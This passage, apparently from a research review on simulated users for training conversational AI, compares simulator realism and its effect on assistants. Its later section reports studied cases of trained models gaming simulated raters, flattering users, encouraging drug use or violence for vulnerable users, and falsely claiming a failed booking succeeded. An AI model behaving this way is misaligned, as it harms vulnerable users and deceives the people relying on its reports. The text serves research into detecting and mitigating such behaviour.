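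The simulator could exploit a fixed discriminator within 75 updates by writing longer messages and taking fewer turns. Gul and colleagues therefore retrained the discriminator every 25 updates on the simulator's latest conversations. They counted a conversation as valid if it met the quality and termination criteria, conveyed at least 80% of the requirements and fooled at least one of three detectors.

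| User | Valid conversations |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol, prompted | 6.7% |
| Best simulator released earlier | 14.1% |
| UserLM-2.0 before reinforcement learning | 27.8% |
| UserLM-2.0 | 46.2% |
| Real people | 80.2% |

For tasks with seven requirements, UserLM-2.0's share dropped to 12.6%, compared with 82% for people. Fooling one of three detectors is also a lenient test. Detectors trained specifically to recognise each simulator gave its conversations an average 25.3% chance of being real before reinforcement learning and 9.4% afterwards. Most of the improvement therefore came from following the goal, and the messages became less natural by the strictest measure.

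### Whether a realistic user trains a better assistant

Suh and colleagues trained several copies of a 3-billion-parameter assistant with GRPO, changing only the simulated user. One simulator was Qwen2.5-14B prompted to play a user, and another was the same model fine-tuned on real users' messages. In a study, 283 people each compared two assistants side by side on a writing task.

The assistant trained with the fine-tuned user won 58.1% of comparisons against the untrained assistant and 57.3% against the assistant trained with the prompted user. The assistant trained with the prompted user won only 50.6% against the untrained assistant, no better than chance. In a separate automated test, a larger fine-tuned simulator produced a better assistant, but larger prompted simulators did not. In that test, gains were large in creative writing and editing, but there was no significant difference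 in mathematics or coding, where success depends less on how the assistant handles the conversation.

The simulator used for testing also affects how the assistants compare. The table gives judges' scores out of 100.

| User in the test | Untrained assistant | Trained with prompted user | Trained with prompted user and personas | Trained with fine-tuned user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted | 68.5 | 88.5 | 87.6 | 88.7 |
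| Fine-tuned | 60.9 | 72.9 | 80.3 | 82.5 |
| Fine-tuned on other conversations | 61.1 | 73.0 | 76.8 | 82.8 |

The assistant trained with the prompted user scores almost as high as the best one when tested with that user. It ranks last among the trained assistants when tested with the fine-tuned user, nearly ten points behind the leader. A developer who tested it only with the simulator used in training would miss the weaker result.

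CollabLLM improved results with people even though its simulated user was a prompted model. Its reward included task success and a length penalty, while Suh and colleagues relied on judges' ratings. Its simulator also copied the style of the user's earlier messages. Either difference might explain the better result, so a prompted user may be good enough in some settings.

The evidence for tool-using agents is weaker. *Not Every User Says It All* (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter agent on shop tasks with either a 20-billion or a 120-billion-parameter simulated user. Halfway through training, each agent did better with the simulator it had trained with, by 3.9 and 8.8 points, but these differences were within the normal variation between tests. Testing with many simulators helps only if they don't share faults. *MIMESIS* (2026) tests with nine simulated users but acknowledges that they may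 share biases and that it has not tested transfer to people.

### Policies that learn to please or manipulate

A policy can also learn to exploit the simulated user. *LOGIGEN* (2026) describes agents finding phrasings that drew extra hints or favourable replies from a predictable simulator. Their training reward kept rising while their real ability declined. Making the simulator's replies more random reduced the problem.

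The risk may be greater when the simulated user also supplies the reward. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) has the simulator rate each answer from the user's point of view. Assistants trained on these ratings scored higher on satisfaction than those trained on an external judge's ratings, with much less compute. But the shopping study showed that satisfaction can be a poor measure of benefit.

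*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users, using KTO, which learns from separate good and bad examples instead of pairs. Within a few rounds, the model learned to encourage drug use or violence when a user wanted approval for it. It also learned to say that a booking had succeeded when the booking tool had failed, because users gave it bad ratings when it admitted the error.

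In the therapy conversations, the model learned to target vulnerable users even when they made up only 2% of the population, and it behaved normally with everyone else. The small number of vulnerable users does little to prevent this if the policy can tell users apart. Suppose encouraging a harmful plan raises the ratings of 2% of users by 0.5 and lowers everyone else's by 0.5. Encouraging such plans with all users changes the average rating by 0.02 × 0.5 − 0.98 × 0.5 = −0.48, but doing so only with the vulnerable users raises it by 0.01, so training favours targeting them.

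If the policy can't tell users apart, it has to treat them all alike. Suppose 30% of users want approval and rate approving responses 0.5 higher, while the others rate them 0.1 lower. Approving of everyone then raises the average rating by 0.15 − 0.07 = 0.08. *Lowering the Bar for Everyone* (2026) studies this case in training for empathy, where some simulated users secretly want validation. The model became more willing to endorse all users, including those who were at fault. When the users' traits were visible, it targeted particular users, as in Williams and colleagues' experiments.

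Williams and colleagues tried two remedies, with limited success:

- **Safety data.** Harmful behaviour fell only slightly in the therapy conversations, even when up to 75% of the training data came from safety datasets. The model did, however, score better on standard safety tests, which could give developers false confidence.
- **Filtering.** GPT-4o-mini removed conversations that it judged harmful before the model could learn from them. This helped in some settings, but in the booking task the model stopped lying and instead tried to talk users out of making the booking.

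These experiments used no real users, partly for ethical reasons. They covered conversations of only one or two turns because training on longer ones was unstable.

Another remedy penalises particular tricks as they appear. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) trained a model to talk with a simulated patient. With the reward model alone, its score kept rising while quality on MindEval, a separate benchmark, improved and then declined. The policy had learned habits such as asking several questions at once, so the method added penalties for them.

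Hindsight simulation deals more directly with harm that the user can't see at the time. It could catch a false booking, because the simulated user would later find no ticket. But it would discourage a model from approving of drug use only if the simulator could predict effects that may take months to appear.
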